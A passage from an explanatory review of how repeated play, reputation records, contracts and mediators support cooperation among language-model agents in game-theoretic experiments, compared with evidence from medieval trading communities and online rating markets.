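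Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for either kind of record, because the method needs a payoff for each combination of models, and with records a player's result depends on everyone in the pool. It is therefore unknown whether play with records would also approach full cooperation once the unreliable models had gone. Running the same test with a pool of only the models that did well in repeated play would answer this directly.

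### Did changing partners cause the drop?

Tewolde and colleagues state in their abstract that cooperation from repeated play falls drastically when co-players vary. Their evidence is a drop from 0.587 under repeated play to 0.321 under Reputation−. But Reputation− both gave players new partners each round and changed their prompts, which showed how those partners had treated others instead of how a familiar partner had treated them.

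CoopEval had no condition with changing partners and no records, so it is unclear whether scores would be even lower there. They might be, since a player would have no reputation to protect. Theory supports this for large groups, and Duffy and Ochs's strangers did cooperate least without information. But the models in CoopEval did worse with the fuller records in all four dilemmas, and often worse with longer ones, so part of the drop could come from how they read records and not from the new partners.

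The nearest condition in CoopEval is the single game without a remedy, which scored 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma. It isn't an adequate substitute, because its prompt doesn't mention later rounds. *SODE* (2026) comes closer. Five agents play a series of matches and see the history of the current match and anonymous totals from earlier ones, but they can't link a partner to any earlier match. However, each match lasts several rounds, so partners don't change every round as they do in CoopEval.

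The safest conclusion, which is narrower than the abstract's, is that these six configurations cooperated much less with changing partners and this kind of record than with a fixed partner. Tewolde warns that the study compares particular implementations, not whole families of remedies. For example, records that labelled each player as good or bad under an agreed rule might do much better.

### Free agreements and perfect enforcement

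Rematching did not disrupt cooperation under mediators and contracts because each game was a single meeting. This is a fair test of the claim that these mechanisms work even when players don't expect to meet again. Most of the models cooperated with whichever models they met, even though they earned nothing from later rounds.

Other test conditions also favoured contracts and mediators. Drafting, voting and signing did not reduce a model's score, and the program observed every action correctly and collected every payment. Players could not disappear before paying, and mediators could not take bribes. The main results for the prisoner's dilemma give a rough idea of how much these conditions matter. In that game, a normalised score equals the points gained over universal defection. With contracts, each player earned 0.43 points a meeting more than under Reputation−, but only 0.07 more than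 under repeated play. If each player lost 0.2 points for every new agreement, contracts would still be worthwhile among strangers, but not for a pair that stayed together and needed a new agreement every round.

The actions were also easy to specify, since a contract had to set payments for at most four labelled moves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has language models negotiate contracts in a game where they move around a board and trade resources. Contracts worked better than ordinary trading, and those precise enough to be written as formal programs consistently worked best.

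### Newer models and other tests

By October 2026, CoopEval's models were no longer their developers' latest. There appears to be no published rerun of the full comparison on newer models, and Tewolde's later post repeats the original scores. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) studies four models released in 2025 and 2026, but only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Stronger models might read records better and defect less in opening rounds, which would narrow the gap between the remedies. They might also write contracts that take more from weaker players.

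Tewolde's follow-up, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), adds another remedy by giving models a score for how similar their co-player's decisions are to their own. A player who expects a similar partner to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate even in a single meeting. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity. But it made little difference whether the score came from relevant decisions or random controls, and the models overestimated their similarity to others when they judged it themselves. A dishonest stranger could exploit this by claiming to be similar.

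CoopEval did not include players designed to exploit the others. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which describes CoopEval as its closest predecessor, adds attackers with prompts optimised for that purpose. It also replaces the small payoff tables with a marketplace for several goods and tests further remedies, including sanctions and a judicial system.

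## Language-model agents with long histories, shared reputations and incomplete contracts

The models in CoopEval saw at most four rounds of history, and their contracts set payments for at most four labelled moves. Deployed software agents may have hundreds of rounds of history with a partner, or sign agreements about work that nobody can fully describe in advance. Other studies examine these conditions, usually with one remedy at a time.

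### More history, less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* tests repeated play in the same four dilemmas as CoopEval. Two or three copies of one model play together for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt puts the chance of another round at 99%. The researchers use seven open models, tell them to aim for long-term rewards and have them reason before each move. They vary how many past rounds the prompt lists, in nine steps from none to 80.

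Averaging the published cooperation rates over the seven models gives these percentages:

| Rounds of history | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43 | 98 | 88 | 87 |
| Public goods | 14 | 78 | 63 | 51 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31 | 74 | 59 | 39 |
| Trust game | 4 | 58 | 40 | 23 |

Players who see no history can't punish a defection, which helps explain the low rates in the first column. Cooperation rises sharply when players see two rounds of history, then falls in every game when they see more.

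In the prisoner's dilemma, though, five of the seven models cooperated almost every time once they saw any history. Most of the fall comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which went from 92% with two rounds of history to 21% with 80. *The Memory Curse* classes 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cursed and the other ten as immune, supposedly because cooperation in those ten stayed at 95% or more. These labels are a little loose. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B counts as immune in the trust game although its rate dips to 90%, and Mistral-7B counts as cursed there although it falls only from 38% to 35%. Still, all 18 cursed combinations had less cooperation with 80 rounds than with two.

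In theory, a longer history can't hurt a player who reasons well, because she can ignore the older rounds, and she may not need them. Under the original payoff table with δ = 0.99, two rounds of punishment lower a defector's payoff by almost 2, while defecting gains her only 1, so a partner can forgive her after two rounds and still deter cheating. Forgetting can also end punishment, as Ellison's amnesties do, but with 80 rounds in the prompt, a single lapse stays visible for 80 rounds.

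To test whether prompt length caused the decline in cooperation, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone can't explain the decline. The result is consistent with the models reading their histories correctly, since a player has good reason to trust a partner after 78 rounds of cooperation and to distrust one after dozens of defections. But because both copies react this way, an early defection leads to others, which then fill the prompt.

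In another test, a model that saw two rounds of history played a copy of itself that saw 80. The player with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. In the public goods game, groups earned less as players with long histories replaced players with short ones. A forgiving agent can therefore do badly after a change of partners, even if the new partner is the same model with a different memory setting.

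Reasoning sometimes made the decline much worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of its trust-game decisions when it reasoned first and in all of them when it gave only its answer. But this was that model's largest effect in the four games, and Gemma-3-12B earned more in the trust game with reasoning than without it (6.3 points a round versus 4.1). Without reasoning, four of the seven models also cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they saw no history. Unconditional cooperation works well between copies, but a player who always defects could exploit it.

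As a proposed remedy, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on examples of long-term reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate then exceeded 95% in all four games. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Testing it against a persistent defector would help to distinguish the two, because a model that had learned to think ahead should stop cooperating.

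### Opponents that are not copies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds.

An opponent who changes strategy without warning poses much the same problem as a new partner, so adjustment within a few rounds is an encouraging result for long partnerships. When partners meet five times on average, though, those few rounds may take up most of the relationship.

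Models also differ from one another, so a new partner may behave differently even if the incentives stay the same. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, inferred the strategies that five models follow and ran tournaments between them. Every model did well in many of the tests, but none was consistent across all of them. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes tournaments run by researchers in London and Oxford, who also found clear differences between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models resemble each other more in competitive games than in cooperative ones.

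A model might instead cooperate with a stranger because it expects the stranger to decide as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other player's choices were correlated with its own, a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself. This kind of cooperation needs no shared history, so rematching alone would not end it. But each model must be able to judge whether a new partner's decisions are correlated with its own, and the models in Tewolde's follow-up to CoopEval overestimated their similarity to others.

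All these findings may depend on how the researchers worded the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that the size of the stakes and the language of the prompt affect the strategies models follow. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing results by keeping the payoffs fixed while varying the agent's persona, the wording of its instructions and the format of its memory. A ranking of remedies is more convincing if it stays the same under these changes.

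### Who judges a reputation

Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied reputation in a game where one agent could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Agents changed partners and could see how each new partner had recently treated others. The agents that earned the most survived into the next generation, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before choosing their own.

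The results differed greatly between models. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than societies of GPT-4o agents. When agents could pay to punish each other, only the Claude societies benefited. Results also sometimes differed considerably between runs with the same model.

Each society contained copies of one 2024 model, so every new partner an agent met was the same model. Under these conditions, records supported cooperation for at least one model. Records may therefore have scored poorly in CoopEval partly because it mixed different models, some of which often defected.

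Mixing models creates another problem if they assign reputations by different standards. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires et al., 2025) tested how 21 models judge people who help or refuse to help someone. The models' judgements largely matched when the person needing help had a good reputation, but differed when that person had a bad one. Individual models were not always consistent either.

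Image scoring and standing differ in how they judge a player who refuses to help a known cheat. If future partners consult different language models, a player who meets a known cheat can't protect his reputation by following either rule. Pires and colleagues simulated populations that followed the models' judgements and found that differences between those judgements could strongly affect how common cooperation became.

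A platform could avoid such disagreements by having one model rate everybody under a published rule. But Pires and colleagues found that prompts, particularly those that stated a goal, could shift the models' judgements, so players would have to trust the platform's judge as clients have to trust a mediator.

### A contract that cannot tell situations apart

Researchers have tried contracts between language models since at least 2023, when Yocum and colleagues had agents in the video game Minecraft sign them and reported preliminary evidence that the contracts helped. Yan and colleagues ran another early trial in 2024. More recently, researchers have studied what happens when a contract cannot cover everything that matters.

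Suppose two firms maintain a computer program together. In some weeks it is best for both to repair faults, and in others for both to add features. Their engineers know which work is best each week, but a court could not establish it. A contract that always rewards the same kind of work will therefore reward the wrong work in some weeks.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) defines a cell as a group of situations that a contract cannot distinguish. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its situations. The two kinds of week in the example form an incontractible cell.

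Their theorem assumes what they call strict incontractibility, which means that under any contract the players could write, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best combinations of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Under this assumption, even the best Nash equilibrium that a contract leaves to self-interested players has a lower total payoff, on average, than the highest possible total.

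The proof is short:

1. In the situations that the assumption describes, the players' equilibrium is not one of the best outcomes, so their total is below the maximum.
2. In all other situations, their total cannot exceed the maximum.
3. The average loss is therefore greater than zero.

Huang and colleagues also show that the loss is at least the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest amount players can lose by missing the best outcome.

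### How much the assumption contains

Conversely, if a contract loses something on average, then in some situation no best outcome is an equilibrium, which is the theorem's assumption. The assumption and the conclusion are therefore equivalent for any given contract. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that a contract must lose something because it cannot tell situations apart.

A contract can sometimes work without specifying in which weeks the firms should repair faults and in which they should add features. If the two firms split all their earnings equally, each earns half the total, so both gain by doing whichever work raises the total most that week. Someone must still verify the earnings. Willis and colleagues' agreements to share rewards rely on the same idea.

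Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if contracts are complete or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs may not need to describe the physical situations that produce them. Huang and colleagues reply that this requires the parties to commit not to renegotiate, which other economists consider unrealistic.

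Two results in the paper's appendix are more informative, because they derive the failure from a specific limit on contracts. In the first, a player can defect without changing anything the contract can verify, so the contract pays her the same either way and she keeps the whole gain from defecting. In the second, the contract's payments are too small to outweigh that gain. The need for verifiable evidence and large enough payments is familiar, but the results show when the theorem's assumption will hold.

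Splitting earnings does not solve the problem of hidden effort. If two firms each pay their own engineers and nobody can check how hard those engineers worked, each firm bears the full cost of its extra effort but receives only half the benefit. Each may therefore do less than would be best for the pair.

### Hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested language models on a prisoner's dilemma with an added effort level. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and to make high or low effort. An enforced contract can depend on the visible action but not on the effort. The players first take turns proposing terms, for up to five turns. If they agree, a separate model translates the text into a program that can fine players, transfer points or replace a player's visible action. The models mostly chose replacement, so many of these contracts resemble mediators more than agreements about payments.

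Suppose a contract makes both players cooperate. Applied to the original payoff table, with everything multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions, the researchers' formula gives these payoffs:

| | Column makes high effort | Column makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Row makes high effort | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| Row makes low effort | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

If Column makes high effort, Row gains 2 by making low effort. But if Column makes low effort, Row earns 19 with high effort and 18 with low effort. In an equilibrium without randomisation, one player therefore makes high effort and the other makes low effort. Together they earn 43, compared with 44 if both make high effort and 20 if they defect without a contract. A contract that cannot depend on effort can still secure 23 of the 24 points available, or 96%. Even if both players make low effort, they gain 16 of the 24.

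The experiment seems to show a much larger loss. These are the average efficiency figures for five models in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, in percent:

| | Told to be selfish | No such instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced contract | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

The 38.9% figure for selfish agents appears to be the share of games in which the two players reached the highest possible total, which is the only measure of total payoff the paper defines for these games. It is not the share of the possible gain that the agents obtained. A pair in which one player works hard and the other does not would score 0 on this measure, although it obtains 96% of the gain in the example.

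The paper also reports that the selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as agents who maximised total earnings without a contract. The shortfall came partly from hidden effort and partly from contracts that failed to secure even the visible action. The selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time.

In games without an effort choice, the gap between the two kinds of agent under enforced contracts fell from about 60 percentage points to 16, which could be due to chance. This supports the claim that hidden effort makes contracts less effective. However, the payoff formula suggests that earnings may fall much less than the rate of reaching the exact optimum.

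### Agents told to care about the total

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build prosocial agents, which give weight to others' payoffs. In their model, such an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the original payoff table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so cooperation is at least as good as defection once λ reaches 1.

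Huang and colleagues made agents prosocial by prompting them to maximise the group's total payoff. The prompt also listed every payoff, so the agents' near-perfect scores mainly show that they could follow this instruction and find the largest total. The scores provide little evidence about whether a model with a genuine tendency to help others would do as well, or would keep that tendency after its developer or user gave it a competing goal. The researchers acknowledge that they used only a prompt and suggest training the tendency into the model instead.

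Telling the other agents to be selfish matters just as much. Models that received neither instruction reached the best outcome in 87% of games with enforced contracts, but in only 9% of games without one. Yet when Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how uninstructed models played without contracts or hidden effort, four of the five had values at or near zero, and only GPT-4o's was clearly higher, at about 4. Most of the gap under contracts in the main comparison therefore comes from the instruction to be selfish.

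Unenforced contracts worked just as well for these uninstructed models, which is surprising if they were maximising their own points. The example prompt that Huang and colleagues publish includes the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", so the result may reflect obedience to the prompt as well as respect for the agreement.

Prosocial agents are vulnerable when partners change, because a selfish stranger could exploit them. These games did not test this, since both players always received the same instruction. Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and propose that agents verify each other's prosociality before they cooperate, perhaps by inspecting source code. Prosociality would then need trustworthy information about strangers, as reputation does.

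### Drafting rules for a shared lake

Their second experiment lasts longer and involves five agents, who fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, and the lake will be full again the next month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A year of sustainable fishing yields 600 tons for the group.

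The agents can adopt a rule whenever three of the five support it, so a majority can bind the other two, unlike in CoopEval.

Enforced rules prolonged fishing but made it less efficient. In groups of selfish agents, fishing lasted 8.3 months on average with enforced rules and 6.2 months without rules. Its efficiency, which compares the catch with the sustainable catch, was 0.65 with enforced rules and 0.84 without rules. Averaged over all groups, enforced rules reduced the total catch by about 28 tons, while unenforced rules increased it by about 32 tons.

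The agents could have written the best rule in one sentence, but they often set limits far too low. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member only 1.5 tons a month when the lake held less than 75 tons, and set no limit otherwise. When an enforced rule was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

None of this follows from the theorem, because nothing about the lake was hidden or unpredictable. In another version, the fish population multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5 each month, so the agents could not know the best catch in advance. Enforced rules then reduced the total catch by about 5 tons, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Unpredictable growth therefore did not make enforced rules work measurably worse. In this experiment, poor drafting was a bigger problem than the limits of what a contract can describe.

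The instruction to maximise the group's catch had a larger effect than either kind of rule. Groups in which all five agents received it caught about 120 tons more over the year than groups of five selfish agents.

Agents broke the same rule less often when they expected it to be enforced. In a small test with one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, Huang and colleagues told some agents that a rule would be enforced and others that it would not. In games with a single move, agents broke the rule in 4% of decisions when they expected enforcement and in 27% when they did not. In the lake game, the figures were 51% and 85%. The lake rule allowed each agent only 3 tons a month, less than a third of the sustainable amount, so many of these violations may have been reactions to a bad rule.

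An enforced rule at the lake lasts until a majority replaces it. A newcomer who took over one of the five places would therefore face the existing limit from the first month, without having to negotiate with the others or know their history. This would make cooperation depend less on who is fishing, but it would also pass on a bad limit to newcomers who never agreed to it. Huang and colleagues did not replace any agents during a run. Replacing some would show whether newcomers keep to an inherited rule and whether they are more willing than the original members to correct it.

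## Evidence from trading communities and online markets

The experiments described so far lasted a few hours or a few hundred simulated rounds, and researchers wrote and enforced the rules. Merchants have had to find their own rules, and for long periods no state could enforce their agreements at a distance. They still sent goods abroad and accepted promises from people they might never meet again. Some of their letters and court papers survive, and online markets now provide far better data on the same problem.

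### News of cheats among the Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants called the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could run off with the goods or report a lower price than he had received. The economic historian Avner Greif argues that agents feared for their reputation across the whole group, because news of cheating travelled in letters and other traders would stop employing the cheat. He defends this account in *The Maghribi traders* (2012).

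The threat works only if merchants the cheat has not harmed also refuse to hire him. In Greif's model, they refuse because he has already lost his other prospects and so must be paid more to stay honest. Nobody punishes merchants who do hire him.

Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 10, δ is 0.9, and one working relationship in five ends each period for reasons outside anyone's control. An honest agent who loses his post finds another at once, but a known cheat never does. Future work is worth ten periods' wages to an honest agent, so a wage of 1 per period makes honesty worth as much as the theft. It is worth only about 3.6 periods' wages to a known cheat, so a merchant would have to pay him 2.8 per period to keep him honest, and hires someone else because it is cheaper.

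This reasoning depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they expect others to keep hiring a cheat, he has as much to lose from cheating again as anyone else, so they have no reason to avoid him. Greif calls this expectation individualist, and the expectation that others will shun a cheat collectivist. He attributes individualist expectations to the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts and on the victim's own response.

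The Maghribis' reputation system let them change partners within the group, but it discouraged them from hiring agents outside it. An outsider could not expect other Maghribis to employ him later, so he had less to lose by cheating. Greif notes that the Maghribis considered trade with the Christian world the most profitable, yet they did not hire the Italian Jewish traders of the time as agents.

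### What the letters can prove

The evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents by or about known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, and only 26 are court documents.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements informally.

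Much of the argument depends on how to read a few letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in the region would go into business with him. Greif says that Edwards and Ogilvie describe this as a case in a court of law because the English translation has the word "court". The original has *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered.

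In another case, from about 1040, Ya'qūb in Fustat accused his agent Yaḥyā in Tunisia of keeping the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yaḥyā money then refused to pay him. Edwards and Ogilvie connect their refusal with debts of his late father's estate, while Greif connects it with the quarrel over the sale. After going to court several times without success, Ya'qūb threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. But he made this threat in an appeal to the court, and Yaḥyā looked to a judge to clear his name. The case is therefore poor evidence that either gossip or a court would have worked alone.

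Greif thinks courts mattered too, because they publicised cheating, helped to define it and settled simple debts, which probably saved the traders from organising boycotts more often. The disagreement is about how much of the enforcement came from courts and how much from boycotts, and a handful of letters isn't enough evidence to decide that.

Greif also compares the Maghribis with the Genoese. About 71% of the Maghribi traders in his sample worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% in Genoa. This fits his account, because an agent who also has his own business loses more if other traders refuse to deal with him after he cheats. About 15% of the content of the Geniza letters concerns other traders' conduct, whereas none of the thousands of letters in one Genoese archive discloses the details of a deal to outsiders. However, the Genoese letters date from the sixteenth century,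 about five hundred years after the Geniza letters.

A third comparison is weaker than it looks because its two figures measure different things. Only 2% of the agents in Greif's Maghribi sample were Muslims, while non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the money that Genoa's merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The first figure is the share of agents who belonged to another religion, so it leaves out any Jewish agents from outside the Maghribi group. The second is the share of money handled by people from any other city, including Christians from the next town.

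Goldberg (2012) describes the same merchants as using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The letters support Greif's account at least in showing that an accusation could lose a trader business with people he had never cheated. We can't tell from them how many agents stayed honest for that reason, because agents who never cheated left no record of a quarrel.

### A judge who keeps the records

Letters between acquaintances work less well as trade grows, because a merchant increasingly deals with people whom none of his correspondents know. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model a remedy based on the law merchant, the commercial rules that private judges applied in medieval Europe. Each round, their traders play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner whom they never meet again. Nothing a trader does can affect his later partners, even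 indirectly, so contagion cannot deter him, and without an institution everyone cheats.

The judge changes each meeting as follows:

1. Before trading, each partner can pay the judge a fee *Q* to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim can complain at a cost *C*, but only if he paid for the query.
4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages *J* to an honest victim.
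5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Nobody can force him.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and reports it to anyone who asks.

Traders deal honestly only if each has asked whether the other has an unpaid judgment and neither does. Otherwise both defect, which in practice may mean they don't trade.

To see why this can work, take the original payoff table with δ = 0.8, a fee of 0.1, a complaint cost of 0.5 and damages of 1.5. It is easiest to start from the end:

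- A cheat who pays loses 1.5 but can go on trading honestly, which earns him 0.9 a round more than mutual defection. He can expect four more rounds, worth 3.6 in total, so he pays.
- A victim spends 0.5 on a complaint and receives 1.5, so he complains.
- Cheating gains a trader 1 and then loses him 1.5, so he deals honestly.
- A trader who skips the query earns only 1 this round instead of 1.9, because he can't complain and his partner will cheat him.

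Checking a partner's past helps to deter cheats from harming others, but whenever people must pay to consult a record, the person who checks bears the whole cost. The model by Milgrom and colleagues gives traders a private reason to check by letting them use the court only if they have consulted the record.

In this example, any damages between 1 and 3.6 would work. With lower damages, cheating is profitable. With higher damages, the cheat would rather give up honest trade than pay, so the victim collects nothing and doesn't bother to complain. A binding contract can make up for patchy enforcement with a larger penalty, but the judge can't, because a cheat will never pay more than future trade is worth to him.

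The system can survive much worse conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating a partner earns seven times as much as an honest deal, a query costs a third of the profit from an honest deal, and a complaint costs three times that profit. The cheat pays a penalty of six times the profit, but the victim receives only half of it. Honest trade is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.9. Complaints and damages can be this expensive because traders who expect them never cheat, so only the query fee reduces their earnings.

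The judge supplies information and a verdict but leaves every decision about trade to the players, whereas a mediator acts for them. The arrangement is also not a binding contract, since the cheat can refuse to pay. Like any record, it relies on traders meeting other people later. But the verdict makes the record much easier to use, because a new partner needs to know only whether there is an unpaid judgment, and a trader who refuses to deal honestly with a known cheat does not damage his own record.

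A dishonest judge could threaten to report a false judgment against an innocent trader who won't pay him. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which traders refuse, because anyone who pays once expects the judge to demand money every time. In the example, a trader who refuses loses one round of honest trade but keeps future trade worth 3.6. If he pays, his best plan is to cheat his next partner and leave, which earns him at most 1.9 before subtracting the bribe. The judge therefore gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee.

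Bribes from real cheats are harder to prevent. If the judge hid a judgment against a cheat, the cheat could gain up to 1.9 in every round and share this with the judge, who earns at most the two fees of 0.1 by being honest. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the most difficult case and do not solve it.

### Did the fairs work this way?

The model draws on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Milgrom and colleagues explain that the fairs admitted only merchants in good standing, so anyone a trader met inside had paid any judgment against him. Merchants therefore did not have to question a judge before each deal.

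The fairs also locked up merchants they caught cheating, so they did not rely on boycotts alone. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts there. Some researchers even doubt that the law merchant existed as a legal code, according to Truth on the Market's review *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*. The model shows that private judges could support trade among strangers without power to compel payment, but it is much weaker evidence that they did so in Champagne. Milgrom and colleagues call the model a stylisation and admit that it doesn't explain how news of a cheat reached other trading centres.

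Their explanation for the later rise of state courts depends less on the history of one fair. When a state can seize a debtor's property, other merchants don't need to boycott him, so they no longer have to look up every partner. In the example, this would save each trader 0.1 a round, minus whatever he pays in taxes for the courts. On this view, strangers could already trade with each other, and states made that trade cheaper.

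### What buyers pay for a seller's record

In online markets, unlike in medieval history, researchers can compare the same seller with and without a reputation. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2003), an established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards under both his usual name and new names. In the published version, Resnick and colleagues found that buyers were willing to pay more for the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

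This discount on newcomers makes it costly for a cheat to change names. Suppose a dealer takes $100 for an item that would have cost him $80 to supply, never sends it, and starts again under a new name. He gains $80 and then loses about $8 on each $100 sale until buyers trust the new name. If that takes 25 sales, he loses about $200 and would have done better to stay honest. The theft pays if it takes only five, or if he plans to retire soon. The discount deters serial cheats in the same way as the poor early rounds in Berker and Conitzer's model, and honest newcomers bear it too.

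Resnick and colleagues also sold under new names with one or two negative ratings. They found that these ratings had no effect on prices, even though the names had few positive ratings to offset them. Buyers rewarded a long good record, but a seller who has just taken a new name may have little to lose from a first complaint.

The experiment covers one dealer and one kind of product. The same honest dealer sold under every name, so the results show only what buyers thought of a seller's record, not whether ratings made other sellers more honest.

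A seller's record can be informative, at least in theory. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) used eBay data to fit a model of how buyers rate sellers. In the model, the likelihood of correctly identifying a seller's type is above 95% after 25 transactions.

Communities also offer a wider choice of partners, an advantage the payoff table leaves out. A buyer who deals only with familiar sellers may not find the postcard he wants. Fudenberg and Wolitzky point out that trade with a wide community can be worthwhile even if trust is harder to maintain, because it allows people to specialise. By their formulas, trade in the community has to create about 36% more value than trade in a fixed pair if one in ten honest deals fails and cheating a cooperator gains a player half as much as mutual cooperation is worth. If cheating gains only a tenth of the value of mutual cooperation,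 about 1% more is enough. Small purchases may therefore suit a market of strangers, while a firm that depends on one expensive component has more reason to keep the same supplier.

### Why ratings lose their meaning

Ratings are useful only if they are honest. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden show that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose over time in five online marketplaces. In an earlier version based on one marketplace, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attribute at least 35% to 45% of the increase to raters lowering their standards rather than sellers improving.

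The researchers explain rating inflation as a gradual process. A rating hurts a seller if it is worse than what future buyers expect to see, and people are reluctant to give a rating that hurts. If most sellers have five stars, a rater who thinks a job deserved four may give five to avoid doing harm. Four stars then become rarer and more damaging, so the next rater is even more reluctant to give them. The researchers were able to check this explanation when a new feedback system was introduced. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but once it became public, the scores began to inflate.

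A hypothetical example shows how much information this can destroy. Suppose one deal in five goes badly, and raters give a positive rating to every good deal and to any bad deal they don't report. If they report 90% of the bad deals, about 2% of positive ratings conceal a bad deal. If they report 30%, the figure rises to about 15%, and the seller's record looks better even though the buyer's risk hasn't changed.

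In Milgrom and colleagues' model, a cheated medieval trader has a better reason to report than an online buyer does, because the trader receives damages that exceed the cost of complaining. A buyer who leaves a bad rating usually gets nothing for it. A platform could give buyers a similar incentive by linking complaints to refunds, though it would then have to check for false claims, as the judge does in the model.

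Sellers can distort ratings too. *Harvesting Ratings* analyses a market in which buyers rate value for money and a new seller competes with an established firm. A good newcomer may cut its prices to earn good ratings, but a bad one may do the same and plan to raise its prices later. Future buyers can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a low price. The initial discount doesn't keep bad sellers out here, because they expect to recover the money once they have misleadingly good ratings.

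### When a good contract weakens an informal one

Adding a formal contract can weaken informal enforcement in a lasting relationship, as George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 1994. They studied an employer who can promise a worker two kinds of bonus. One depends on a measure that a court can verify. The other depends on the employer's own judgment, and is credible only because the employer wants to preserve the relationship. If the formal contract is good enough, the employer loses little by breaking the informal promise and relying on the contract alone, so the worker stops believing the promise.

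The same effect appears with the original payoff table. At δ = 0.8, a fixed pair can cooperate through grim trigger and earn 2 each a round. If a formal contract becomes available that would give each player 1.8 a round, perhaps because it costs 0.2 to run, the two would prefer it to defecting forever after a betrayal. A player who betrays therefore loses only 0.2 in each of the four later rounds he can expect, or 0.8 in total, which is less than the 1 he gains. Informal cooperation fails, and the pair has to use the contract and earn 1.8 each a round.

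A worse contract would have left the players better off. If it gave each of them only 1.5 a round, a player who betrayed the other would lose 2 points over the four later rounds, so they could keep trusting each other and earn 2 a round. The contract does harm once it is worth more than 1.75 a round, unless it is perfect. Strangers who meet once have no informal cooperation to lose, so either contract improves on the 1 they would earn without one.

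Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found cases in which formal and informal incentives work only in combination. Suppose a contract makes a defector pay the other player 0.5. This is too little to prevent defection in a single meeting, but it halves the gain from betraying a cooperator. Mutual defection, the fallback after cheating, still earns each player 1. Repeated play can therefore support cooperation once δ reaches one third, instead of one half. At δ = 0.4, the contract and repeated play can support cooperation together, but neither is enough alone.
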